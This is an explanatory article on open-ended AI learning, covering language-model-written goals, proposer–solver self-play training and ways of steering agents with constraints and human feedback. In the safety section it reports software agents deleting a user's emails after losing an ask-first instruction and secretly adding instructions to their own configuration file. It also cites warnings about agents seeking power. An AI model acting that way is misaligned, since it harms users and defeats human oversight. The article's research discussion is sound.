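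The scores are geometric means of the success rates on a project's milestones. The difference between the top two averages is too small to matter, so goals and rewards from a language model did about as well as those the game's designers wrote. The comparison isn't exact, because only CODE-SHARP's agent had a planner to choose its next skill. The planner can't account for the whole result, since the flat version had the same plans and averaged 14.1. The researchers also kept every agent's health from falling too low, so none had to learn to stay alive.

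An agent needs more than a good list of goals, and much of the success here depended on how the agent practised. The average fell to 31.9 without the preference for rare opportunities, to 21.2 when the researchers also removed the extra reward for hard skills, and to 13.5 when they also ended the episode after each target instead of letting the agent carry on from where it was.

### Scoring discoveries against a list

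These systems are supposed to find skills that nobody specified, yet their scores come from lists that people wrote. The 22 achievements of Craftax-Classic came with the game, and Bornemann and colleagues added the 20 for XLand-MiniGrid and the 98 for the kitchen. To keep the lists from influencing the process, they deleted every reference to the 22 achievements from the language model's input and finalized the 98 before any run began. But if the model's training data included text about Minecraft, it probably already contained goals such as making an iron pickaxe. A high score shows that the system can find and teach skills that people value, but it is weaker evidence that the system can discover skills nobody specified.

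A list of milestones also misses some discoveries. In the dark mines, CODE-SHARP invented a skill for walking to the edge of the lit area, then another for placing a torch there. By repeating the second skill, the agent extended the lit area and explored the level, although exploring isn't part of either skill's definition. One project has a milestone for placing a torch, but none of the lists has one for exploring the dark this way.

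Scoring goals against a list can also penalise sensible ones. Du and colleagues tested ELLM in a simulated house, where the agent had to put misplaced objects where people in a survey thought they belonged. The language model suggested putting a vase on the living-room table, which counted as a mistake because it didn't match the survey. CODE-SHARP's researchers tested each achievement by asking the agent for the skill with the most similar name, so a score of zero may mean that the agent lacks the skill or that the skill has an unexpected name.

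Other measures have their own problems. In its kitchen experiment, *OMNI* counted how many of the tasks generated during training the agent had learned, which can favour a method that generates easy tasks. Bornemann and colleagues also measured complexity, which they define as 1 plus the complexities of all a skill's prerequisites:

$$C(\sigma)=1+\sum_i C(u_i)$$

A task's complexity is 1 plus the complexities of the tasks it directly requires. Finding a tree scores 1, mining wood 2, placing a table 3 and making a wood pickaxe 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Finding stone scores 1, so mining stone scores 1 + 6 + 1 = 8 and making a stone pickaxe 1 + 2 + 8 + 3 = 14. Average complexity rose steadily over the long run. This measure needs no human-written list, but a long chain of pointless steps would score just as well. Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness needs no list either, but it does require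 someone to choose an observer.

### Writing rewards for a given task

A language model can write a reward more easily when someone has already chosen the task. Eureka, for example, generates reward functions for a stated objective and improves them. The self-improving agents in *Hyperagents* (2026) also got better at designing robot rewards for tasks that people had set. Such systems save an engineer the work of writing the reward, but a person still has to think of the task.

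SCALAR is closer to CODE-SHARP because it also links skills to their prerequisites, but people supply the goal it plans backwards from and define the kinds of skill it can use. Bornemann and colleagues compared the two on collecting diamonds. Their CODE-SHARP agents trained for 100 million steps without a set goal, then for 200 million more on the diamond skills and their prerequisites. They succeeded in 63.2% of episodes, compared with a published figure of 45% for SCALAR after a billion steps on the task. The methods differ in too many ways to show that undirected practice was responsible for the higher success rate, but the agents evidently could specialise after it.

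A method in *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (2025) lies between the two approaches. A person states an intention, and a model turns it into a score $f(s')$ for each state. The method multiplies METRA's reward by this score:

$$r=f(s')\,\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

If $f$ is 1 on the kitchen floor and 0 on the carpet, a vacuum cleaner gets no reward for moving onto the carpet but can still find its own ways of moving around the kitchen. This lets a person rule out some behaviour without choosing the skills.

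### A model that watches the attempt

CODE-SHARP's programs check conditions such as "the agent has at least one stone", so they need direct access to the game's internal state. Commercial games usually don't provide this, and a real kitchen doesn't either. *SIMA 2*, DeepMind's agent for 3D games, uses a model to judge video of the attempt instead. One Gemini model looks at the game and sets a task that the agent can probably do from where it is. A second watches the attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The agent, a fine-tuned Gemini model, then trains on the scored attempts.

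The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game that the agent had never trained on. They first used a fixed set of tasks written by people, such as picking up sticks or putting out a campfire. The agent initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of practice, it scored above 50 on every task, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played for hours. The same judge provided both these scores and the training signal, so some of the improvement could come from learning what the judge scores highly.

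This objection applies less to the next experiment. Gemini chose the tasks, focusing on skills where the agent was weak, and the agent learned to use ASKA's unfamiliar crafting menu. With step-by-step instructions from the researchers, the agent then got much further in the game than before, building a shelter within an hour. But the prompt still told Gemini to favour skills that help a player progress, such as gathering resources and building.

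Later systems extend this division of labour to software. In *RSIAgent* (2026), one agent sets tasks in an unfamiliar computer environment, another attempts them and a third verifies the results. They save what they learn as notes and leave the model's weights unchanged. In *SPADE* (2026), a single model both writes training environments as code and learns to solve them.

### What people still supply

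The task setter in SIMA 2 works only because the agent can already play. Without training on game controls, Gemini models succeeded at 3.2% to 7.0% of the tasks in the games that SIMA 2 trained on. Most of the agent's training data is recordings of people playing, and contractors suggested most of the tasks for its first round of reinforcement learning. The team also adjusted the judge's scoring instructions until its scores agreed with people's preferences between pairs of attempts.

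CODE-SHARP uses no recordings, but its prompts contain a lot of advice about what makes a skill worth learning. They rule out single actions, such as turning round, and goals so broad that any object would do. They also state that mining two pieces of wood isn't a new skill if the agent can already mine one. OMNI makes the same distinction between interesting and boring tasks. People also wrote the categories for proposals and four kinds of advice for mutations, such as removing unnecessary requirements. This advice applies to many games, so it constrains the agent much less than a reward for diamonds would. But as *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* (2025) observes, an agent's choice of goals always depends on its implementation and instructions, even if the instruction is as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment".

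Some of these rules probably matter a great deal. CODE-SHARP rejects repeated proposals, and the program, not the model, selects what the agent practises. This prevents a model from settling on one familiar goal, as most models did in the potion experiment.

The largest human contribution is the text that the language model learned from. Bornemann and colleagues measured how much their system relies on this text by withholding the source code of Craftax-Classic and telling the model only which objects existed and what information the game tracks. The median success rate hardly changed, at 96.8% compared with 96.3%, but the mean fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. The agent still did well at most of what it had learned before, but it never learned to make iron tools or collect diamonds. The model had used recipes from Minecraft, which differ from those in Craftax, and the agent couldn't correct the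 mistake through practice.

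## Do language models learn more when they set their own problems?

In CODE-SHARP, the language model writes the goals and a separate network practises them, so the language model's own abilities don't change. Other researchers train the language model itself, both as a proposer that sets problems and as a solver that tries to answer them. The solver is rewarded for correct answers, and the proposer is rewarded for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. As the solver improves, the proposer has to set harder problems to keep being rewarded.

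### Alice and Bob

Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric self-play for automatic goal discovery in robotic manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm in a similar way. One policy, Alice, moves objects on a table for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement becomes the goal. A second policy, Bob, starts from the same initial arrangement and tries to reach that goal. Alice earns 1 point for setting a valid goal and 5 more if Bob fails.

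Alice can't earn this reward by setting impossible goals, because she has to reach each goal herself with the same kind of arm. When Bob fails, he can learn by imitating what she did. After training only on Alice's goals, Bob could set a table, stack blocks and solve simple puzzles. The researchers still decided how close an object had to be to its target to count as in place.

A language model that writes its own problems can write a question that has no answer, or one that it can't answer itself. The reward for writing problems therefore has to discourage impossible ones, and training needs a source of correct answers.

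### Where the answers come from

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses Python to get the answers. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. If the program reverses a list and drops the first item, the input [1, 2, 3] gives [2, 1]. The solver must predict the output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program from examples of inputs and outputs, and Python checks its answer. The system throws out programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different outputs on two runs.

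In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a model separately, one to write mathematics problems and the other to solve them, without an outside checker. The solver answers each problem ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct.

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from documents. The proposer reads a passage and writes a question that the passage answers, and the solver must answer it without seeing the passage. Early in training, the proposer read a text about the solar system and asked for the Moon's diameter, which the text states. Later it used the same text to ask how far away a star must be for an alien planet's moon to cover it exactly.

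### What the proposer earns

Let $p$ be the share of the solver's attempts that count as correct. Absolute Zero's proposer earns

$$r=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } p=0 \text{ or } p=1\\ 1-p & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

R-Zero's proposer earns $1-2\,|p-\tfrac12|$, minus a penalty for problems that resemble others in the same batch. SPICE uses the variance of the results, $p(1-p)$, which is largest when half the attempts succeed:

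$$r=\exp\left(-\frac{(p(1-p)-0.25)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

Before any penalties, the rewards are:

| Attempts that count as correct | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Can't occur | 0.04 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

Absolute Zero's reward is highest for the hardest problems that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty. A problem solved once in ten attempts gets a reward of 0.9. Liu and colleagues tested three rewards within SPICE, and the average benchmark score was 40.7 with Absolute Zero's, 43.6 with R-Zero's and 44.9 with their own.

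All of these formulas use difficulty as a proxy for learning progress. This can fail in the same way as it does for the vacuum cleaner that meets the cat half the time whatever it does. If a question is ambiguous and the solver's answers split evenly between two readings, R-Zero's proposer earns the full reward, even though the solver has nothing to learn from the question.

### Compared with problems written by people

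Absolute Zero's best-known result is that a 7-billion-parameter model trained without human-written problems beat similar models trained on tens of thousands of them. Its average across programming and mathematics was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best of the others. But the two models started from different versions of Qwen2.5. The table instead compares models with the same starting point, using the best available model trained on human-written problems in each case:

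| Starting model | Before training | Human-written problems | Self-set problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 44.3 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 20.5 | 19.2 |

Self-set problems worked better for one starting model and slightly worse for the other two. Most of the models in the middle column had practised only programming or only mathematics, which puts them at a disadvantage on a combined average. The Coder model's transfer between subjects is more impressive. It set itself only programming problems, but its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1.

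R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average mathematics score from 42.6 to 49.1 in three rounds and also improved its general reasoning. When Huang and colleagues trained the same model on human-labelled problems instead, it did better than R-Zero on six of ten benchmarks, mostly by a few points or less. Using R-Zero first and then the human-labelled problems gave a mathematics average 2.35 points higher than the human-labelled problems alone. Even problems from an untrained proposer produced about a quarter of R-Zero's improvement in the 4-billion-parameter model and half of it in an 8-billion-parameter one, according to figures on the *R-Zero* project page.

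Liu and colleagues ran all three systems themselves on 11 benchmarks of mathematics and general reasoning. They also tried a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as a proposer that didn't learn:

| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Larger, fixed proposer | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
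| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE did best every time, even against a proposer with four or more times as many parameters. The comparison doesn't include a model trained on human-written problems, so it shows that SPICE is a better way to generate problems than the alternatives, but not that its problems can replace human-written ones.

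### What happens after more rounds

R-Zero's gains don't last. The 4-billion-parameter model's score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth round, and a 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after the first. Li, He and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds in *R-Diverse*, and the larger model's score dropped to 42.9, almost its starting score.

One cause is that the solver trains on wrong answers. Huang and colleagues compared the solver's majority answers with GPT-4o's and found that agreement fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third. As the proposer set harder problems, the majority was wrong more often, and training reinforced its mistakes. R-Zero keeps only problems on which three to seven of the solver's ten answers agree, but the most common answer can still be wrong.

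Another cause is repetition. R-Zero penalises repetition only when problems in the same batch share too much wording, so the proposer can reuse problems from earlier rounds or change the story around the same calculation, such as by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels. GPT-4o classified 71% of new problems as duplicates of earlier ones at first, and 84% later.

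R-Diverse adds a memory of past problems and compares new problems with them by the methods needed to solve them. A second model translates each problem into a short program with neutral variable names, and the proposer loses reward if the program resembles earlier ones. The solver also practises some old problems so it doesn't forget them. With these changes, the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving after five rounds, when it reached 52.6. But GPT-4o counted 53% of the new problems as duplicates, and five rounds are too few to show that the gains would continue.

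Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. Accuracy peaked in round 4, levelled off and began to decline in round 9. To find out why, they trained a small language model on each round's problems and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. If $\bar\ell(D)$ is its average error on a set of texts $D$, the new information in round $t$ is

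$$C_t=\bar\ell(D_t)-\bar\ell(D_{t-1})$$

This measure reached zero in round 3, one round before accuracy peaked, so by this standard R-Zero stopped producing anything new very early. The small model has much the same role as the observer in Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness. Wang and colleagues use the measure to favour unfamiliar material and to stop training when little remains. But the measure would also rise if the proposer began writing nonsense, so it doesn't show on its own whether new material is worth learning.

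Researchers disagree about what matters most for stable training. In *Survive or Collapse*, a strict filter on training problems kept training stable under every reward tested, and no reward was enough without the filter. SPICE relies instead on outside documents, and in one test its average score was 43.9 with them and 40.7 without them. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that even when training is stable, models taught by their own signals level off below those trained with true answers. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) points to a growing number of studies in which the ability being trained still improves while others decline.

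### Practising in software

Proposers can also set tasks that involve tools. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a proposer and a solver on questions that require searching for information, and *Agent0* extends the scheme to problems that take several steps and require tools. An agent can also practise without changing its weights. SkillWeaver, for example, proposes skills and then practises them on websites.

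Edy, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Daedalus*, have an agent write itself advice about unfamiliar software. A session goes like this:

1. An explorer tries out the software, proposes a task with conditions for success, and completes the task itself to show that it is possible.
2. A solver attempts the task, and a language model judges whether it met the conditions.
3. After a failure, another model reads the record and writes a piece of advice, which the solver has in front of it on the next attempt. Further failures lead to revisions.
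4. The system keeps the advice only if the solver then succeeds three times in a row. It gives up after eight failures.
5. If the task was too easy or too hard, the explorer adjusts it and the solver tries again.

In one session the solver completed the first task immediately, so the explorer made it harder. The solver then failed twice. It succeeded three times with the second version of the advice, and the system kept that version.

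The solver can succeed three times in a row by luck. Suppose it would complete a task half the time regardless of the advice. Its chance of three straight successes is one in eight, and after its first failure it gets up to seven attempts at such a run, so the system would keep some useless advice about 61% of the time. If the solver would complete the task only one time in five, this would happen about 5% of the time.

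Tests on other tasks are therefore better evidence that the advice helps. Edy and colleagues used three benchmarks: AppWorld, where agents operate apps by writing code, the retail part of τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and AutomationBench, which covers business software. The figures are percentages of tasks completed:

| Source of advice | AppWorld | τ²-bench | AutomationBench |
|---|---|---|---|
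| None | 44.3 | 57.5 | 31.7 |
| Self-set tasks | 60.2 | 67.5 | 36.0 |
| The benchmark's own practice tasks, same method | 60.8 | 70.0 | 40.0 |

Self-set tasks gave most of the benefit of tasks written by people, though less of it on AutomationBench. Advice produced by one model also helped others. GPT-5.4-mini gained 16.8 points on AppWorld with advice from Qwen models and 15.9 with advice from its own model family. This suggests that much of the advice described how the software works rather than one model's weaknesses.

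### Exploring before the task is known

Daedalus needs the solver's failures as well as exploration. When Edy and colleagues built advice from exploration alone, the agent did worse than it did with no advice, possibly because language models aren't good at exploring unless they are trained to.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave agents no task and up to 100 steps to explore text environments involving housework, science experiments and crafting. They scored each agent by the share of listed checkpoints it found, such as important objects, places and available actions. Agents trained to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few familiar things. This is direct evidence that training on task rewards can narrow behaviour in ways that matter for later tasks.

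Ye and colleagues then alternated ordinary task training with training that rewarded the share of checkpoints found. The resulting agents explored more widely and did better on tasks, especially when they could first explore, write a summary of what they had learned, and consult it while working. But the researchers chose the checkpoints for each environment in advance, so the agents learned to explore from a predefined reward.

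### New skills or more reliable ones?

Absolute Zero, R-Zero and SPICE report benchmark scores based on one answer per problem or an average over several. Such scores can rise because a model more reliably finds solutions it could already reach, as in the dispute over ordinary training on checked answers.

R-Zero seems the most likely to only reinforce what the model already does, because its solver is rewarded for giving its own most common answer. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training* (2026) argues that rewards drawn from a model's own answers generally sharpen its existing preferences, and that performance falls once the model's confidence no longer matches its correctness. Absolute Zero checks answers by running Python, which can show that the model's usual answer is wrong. But its proposer earns nothing for problems the solver never solves, which keeps practice close to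 what the solver can already do.

Clearer evidence of new abilities comes from an agent trained on problems written by people. In *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration*, Szot, Kirchhof and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent to write down a strategy before acting, to vary its strategies more than its actions, and to learn from failed strategies. The original model solved 69% of the training problems at least once in 2,048 attempts. With a single attempt per problem, the best of the usual training methods solved 64% and the new method solved 73%, so the new method must have learned to solve some problems that the original model never did. This suggests that how an agent explores can matter more than who sets its tasks.

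When language models set their own problems, people no longer have to predefine the list of tasks, but they still predefine the checker. In Absolute Zero, the correct answer depends on the program, but the rule that the solver's answer must match Python's result is fixed, as is the formula for the proposer's reward. Similarly, one rule in XLand gave a different reward function for each of a vast number of goals. A proposer can invent problems that nobody anticipated, but only ones that the checker can mark. Absolute Zero excludes programs with random results, and Huang and colleagues say that R-Zero is hard to apply to creative writing or conversation, where no answer is objectively correct.

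SPICE can set problems on any subject with suitable documents, provided that the answer is a multiple-choice option or a short expression that a program can compare with the original. *G-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the proposer and solver. A language model acting as judge can assess many more kinds of work than Python can, but its verdicts are less certain, and if it learns alongside the solver, the two can start making the same mistakes.

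## What can go wrong when an agent chooses its own goals, and how is it steered?

A predefined reward limits what an agent learns, but it specifies something the designer wanted. An agent that sets its own goals can learn far more, including things nobody wants. The vacuum cleaner that practises pushing a chair to different places might next try pushing it down the stairs. That goal is new and the cleaner can get better at it, so selecting goals by novelty or learning progress would not rule it out.

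### Why open-ended learning is hard to predict

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) distinguishes what the designer wants (the ideal objective), what the program rewards (the explicit incentives) and what the resulting agent pursues (the agent incentives). Agent incentives can differ from explicit ones. For example, evolution rewards survival and reproduction, yet many people use birth control.

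In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer tries to translate the ideal objective directly into a reward, whereas in open-ended search the explicit incentive is more like a guess about which conditions will eventually produce something useful. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to someone regulating an economy. Small changes at the start can have large effects much later, so the designer may not be able to tell in advance whether a rule will lead to safe results.

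The paper gives examples from nature of both successful and failed attempts at control. Breeders made foxes tame in only 30 generations, so people can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process has already produced. But cane toads, which people released in Australia to solve one problem, did great ecological damage without solving it. These are loose analogies, and the paper makes few firm recommendations. It does propose a useful experiment in which researchers run an open-ended program for a while, copy it, continue the copies with different random numbers, and see how far they diverge.

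Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, derive unpredictability from the definition of open-endedness itself. They adopt the definition by Hughes and colleagues, under which an observer who stops learning will always find some later artifacts harder to predict. If $h(A)$ is the harm that artifact $A$ would do and $M_t$ is the observer's model at time $t$, the estimated risk is

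$$R_t(A)=\mathbb{E}[h(A)\mid M_t]$$

A safety check at time $t$ is inadequate if this risk is below an acceptable limit for one future artifact but above it for a later one.

A system can be unpredictable without being dangerous. A program that writes ever more surprising melodies, for example, might never hurt anyone. In discussing human values, Sheth and colleagues similarly acknowledge that novelty and learnability alone don't imply misalignment. Learnability is also somewhat reassuring, because an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting what the system will do next. Unpredictability is therefore a good reason to keep checking an open-ended system, as they recommend, but a weaker reason to expect harm. They also assert that safety, speed and novelty form a trilemma, in which improving any two must worsen the third, but they neither prove nor measure this.

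The real-world examples involve OpenClaw, a software agent that acts on a user's behalf. When its memory filled up, one OpenClaw agent lost an instruction to ask before acting and began deleting its user's emails. It was still pursuing a task someone had given it, so this is evidence about long-running agents more than about self-set goals. In a case closer to self-set goals, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

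According to Sheth and colleagues, agents with a fixed reward are easier to predict than open-ended systems because they favour whatever scores highly. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns that even goals that seem harmless can lead an agent to seek power or protect itself as a means to an end, and that people can lose control of an agent even if they specify its goal perfectly.

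### Separating practice from deployment

An agent can have broad skills without choosing what to do with them. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes moving by oneself from acting on goals one has set for oneself. This suggests a compromise in which an agent invents goals while it practises and follows goals people give it once it is deployed. Many of the robots described earlier fit this pattern. BFM-Zero's humanoid, for example, acts on whatever reward or target pose a person gives it.

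The compromise depends on a clear boundary between practice and work. An agent that practises on a physical robot or in live software can do damage before anyone gives it a task. Hughes and colleagues also consider agents that keep learning in the real world, where no such boundary exists. They describe open-ended search as a very aggressive form of exploration and hope that methods for making ordinary exploration safer will help.

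### Rolling, falling and straying

Simulated agents that choose their own goals often learn harmful habits. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a four-legged robot trained with METRA moved mostly by rolling. They also list tripping and entering pitfalls among the behaviours that agents can learn without a reward.

A physical robot can't roll around all day without consequences, as a simulated one can. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020), falls could easily damage the robot's motors, and each reset took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking. That robot was learning from a task reward, and one that tries movements for the sake of variety might well fall more often. There is little direct evidence on this, partly because researchers avoid the risk. For instance, Cui and colleagues trained their robot in simulation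 first.

Steering a robot away from unwanted behavior can broaden its skills. Kim and colleagues trained a classifier on four videos of a robot running and four of random movement, then multiplied METRA's reward by the classifier's score. The robot learned to run upright and covered more ground than it had by rolling. However, making the running videos required a robot that could already run.

### A limit on tipping over

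Grillotti, Coiffard and colleagues (2025), in *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities*, trained a physical robot without first using a simulator. Their method, URSA, gave a Unitree A1 five hours of real experience, from which it learned a world model to practise in. A network compresses the robot's joint angles and body height into two numbers, and a skill $z$ is a target for their average over time. For each skill, the policy tries to solve

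$$\max V(s,z)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|(1-\gamma)\psi(s,z)-z\|_2\le\delta,\quad C(s,z)\le 0$$

$V$ is the expected return from a hand-written reward that is mainly for moving forward. $\psi$ is the expected discounted total of the two numbers, so the first constraint keeps the robot close to the skill it is supposed to perform. $C$ is the expected discounted total of a safety cost, which at each step is 0.7 minus a score for how upright the robot is. URSA adds a posture to its collection of possible skills only if the upright score is above 0.7.

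The safety limit applies to a total, so it is looser than a ban on falling. Suppose the score is 1 when the robot is upright and 0 when it is on its side. Each upright step adds −0.3 to the total, and each fallen step adds 0.7. Ignoring discounting, the robot could spend 30% of its time on its side and still stay within the limit.

In simulation, URSA's skills covered four times as many combinations of average joint angles as those of two comparison methods. One of those methods learned a single gait, and the other learned eight skills. The variety helped when the researchers disabled joints or whole legs on the physical robot. URSA tried eight skills to find one that still worked, and it did best in three of five kinds of damage, with two runs of each. But Grillotti and colleagues don't report how often the robot fell or how it behaved without the safety limit, so we can't tell how much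 the limit improved safety or reduced variety.

This setup relied heavily on human judgement, since people chose the reward, the threshold for being upright, and what the network should compress. Someone also had to bring the robot back whenever it left its training area. A hand-written limit protects only against harms that the designer foresees, a weakness it shares with predefined rewards. Grillotti and colleagues suggest that robots could instead learn safety limits from data.

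### Asking people as training goes on

People can also judge behaviour they didn't foresee, if they see it while the agent is still learning. Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2025), in *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery*, show a person two short clips of the agent and ask which is better. A network learns a reward $\hat r$ from the answers. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the totals of $\hat r$ over the two clips, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is

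$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

The agent then trains on a mixture of this reward and a METRA-style reward for variety:

$$r=\alpha\,\hat r(s,a)+\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s)\big)^\top z$$

A higher $\alpha$ gives people's preferences more weight.

They tested this in a simulated round room with four hazardous areas. After the agent learned its skills, a controller learned to combine them to reach random goals outside the hazards. The controller earned a reward only for reaching the goal and received no information about where the hazards were.

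| How the agent learned its skills | Goals reached | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|
| Variety only (LSD, a forerunner of METRA) | 99.5% | 12.0 |
| Variety and preferences together | 98.5% | 6.7 |
| Preferences first, then variety | 68.9% | 3.9 |

Adding preferences cut the safety cost by almost half and lowered the success rate by only one percentage point. Putting them first made the agent safer still, but it failed to reach nearly a third of the goals. The same figures show a weakness in letting agents practise freely and having people set the goals later. The controller ran into more hazards when its skills came from unguided practice, even though the researchers had chosen its goals.

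A program simulated the person in most of these tests. With only 40 comparisons, the skills were about as poorly aligned as with none. Hussonnois and colleagues also made 1,400 judgements themselves, which took an hour and led to similar results, although they knew the task well.

Comparisons work less well when people want several kinds of skill, since a preference for one clip over another may give little information about whether the agent is running or jumping. *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2026) instead asks people to name the behaviour they see or mark it as irrelevant. The method gives each named category an equal share of the skill codes, so that the agent can't concentrate on the easiest one. It also looks for clips that probably show something relevant. Only 2% of the simulated hopper's clips did, so random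 selection would have wasted most of the labels.

On a map with 2 to 16 target areas, the comparison-based method got much worse once there were four areas, while labels led to even coverage. In a small test with real feedback, the researchers gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes.

The main robot experiments used up to 1,400 simulated labels, and the relevant categories were the same tasks the researchers later tested the agent on. The agent could still find its own ways of running or hopping, but people had chosen the kinds of skill in advance, much as in multi-goal reinforcement learning. Hussonnois and colleagues acknowledge that this method learns only skills that are meaningful to people, though they consider that desirable for safety.

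### Forty labels

Luan, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLIE*, leave the kinds of skill open and ask only whether a short clip is good, neutral or bad. For most tasks they used 40 clips of 20 steps each. COLLIE spreads these few labels across many states by using METRA's representation, in which states a few steps apart lie close together. If $d_b$, $d_n$ and $d_g$ are the distances from a state to the nearest bad, neutral and good examples, the state's weight is

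$$w(s)=\frac{e^{-d_n}+2e^{-d_g}}{e^{-d_b}+e^{-d_n}+e^{-d_g}}$$

COLLIE multiplies METRA's reward by this weight. At distances of 1 from a bad example, 2 from a neutral one and 3 from a good one, the weight is 0.42. If the good and bad examples are swapped, the weight is 1.58, so the reward for the same movement is almost four times as large. COLLIE doesn't train an extra network on the labels, which reduces the risk of fitting a handful of examples too closely.

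The method assumes that states a few steps apart are about equally desirable. This is often true, but the edge of a hole may be only one step from the bottom.

To measure safe coverage, Luan and colleagues divided the ground into squares, then added a point for each safe square the agent visited and subtracted one for each unsafe square. In the last column, a hand-written weight replaces the one COLLIE works out from labels:

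| Simulated robot and task | METRA | COLLIE | Hand-written weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, go north | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 |
| Ant, stay within a range | −1,247 | 362 | 621 |
| Ant, avoid holes | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 |
| Half-cheetah, don't flip | 187 | 216 | 210 |

COLLIE's big gains are on the first two tasks, where "unsafe" mostly means that the ant entered an area the researchers had ruled out, and METRA received no information about those areas. On the task with holes, COLLIE did no better than METRA. With 20 or 10 labels, its score fell below METRA's, to 830 and 766, so very sparse guidance can be worse than none. The labels came from a program that applied the researchers' rules, but COLLIE still did well on two tasks when some labels near the boundaries were random.

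### Agents that people can teach

These methods let people judge what an agent has already done, but a teacher can also suggest what to try next. In their 2021 paper on teachable agents, Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent that decided everything alone, with no regard for people's needs, would be "useless, perhaps even dangerous". They base their alternative on research on children, who learn through direct instruction, free play and guided play. In guided play, which may be the most effective of the three, an adult steps in to make the child's own discoveries more fruitful.

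A teacher could influence how such an agent represents its goals or how often it picks each one. If the vacuum cleaner started practising with the chair near the stairs, its owner might suggest pushing the chair under the table instead. The cleaner would add this to its goals and still decide how much to practise each one. This would leave more room for invention than a fixed list of categories, and would let the owner respond to unforeseen dangers.

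Sigaud and colleagues list 19 properties that such teaching requires of the learner, the teacher and their interaction. By their own assessment, IMAGINE fully had five of them, while GANGSTR, a later agent, had 11 when combined with a teaching protocol called HME. Neither could learn by watching someone or recognise that someone was trying to teach it. The researchers were also generous in places, counting IMAGINE as an open-ended learner even though it would eventually run out of new goals.

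The paper is a research plan, so it has no results on how teaching affects safety or breadth. Teaching would also take people more work than providing 40 labels, because a good teacher has to keep track of what the learner can nearly do and adjust the help to match, and an open-ended learner would need this indefinitely.
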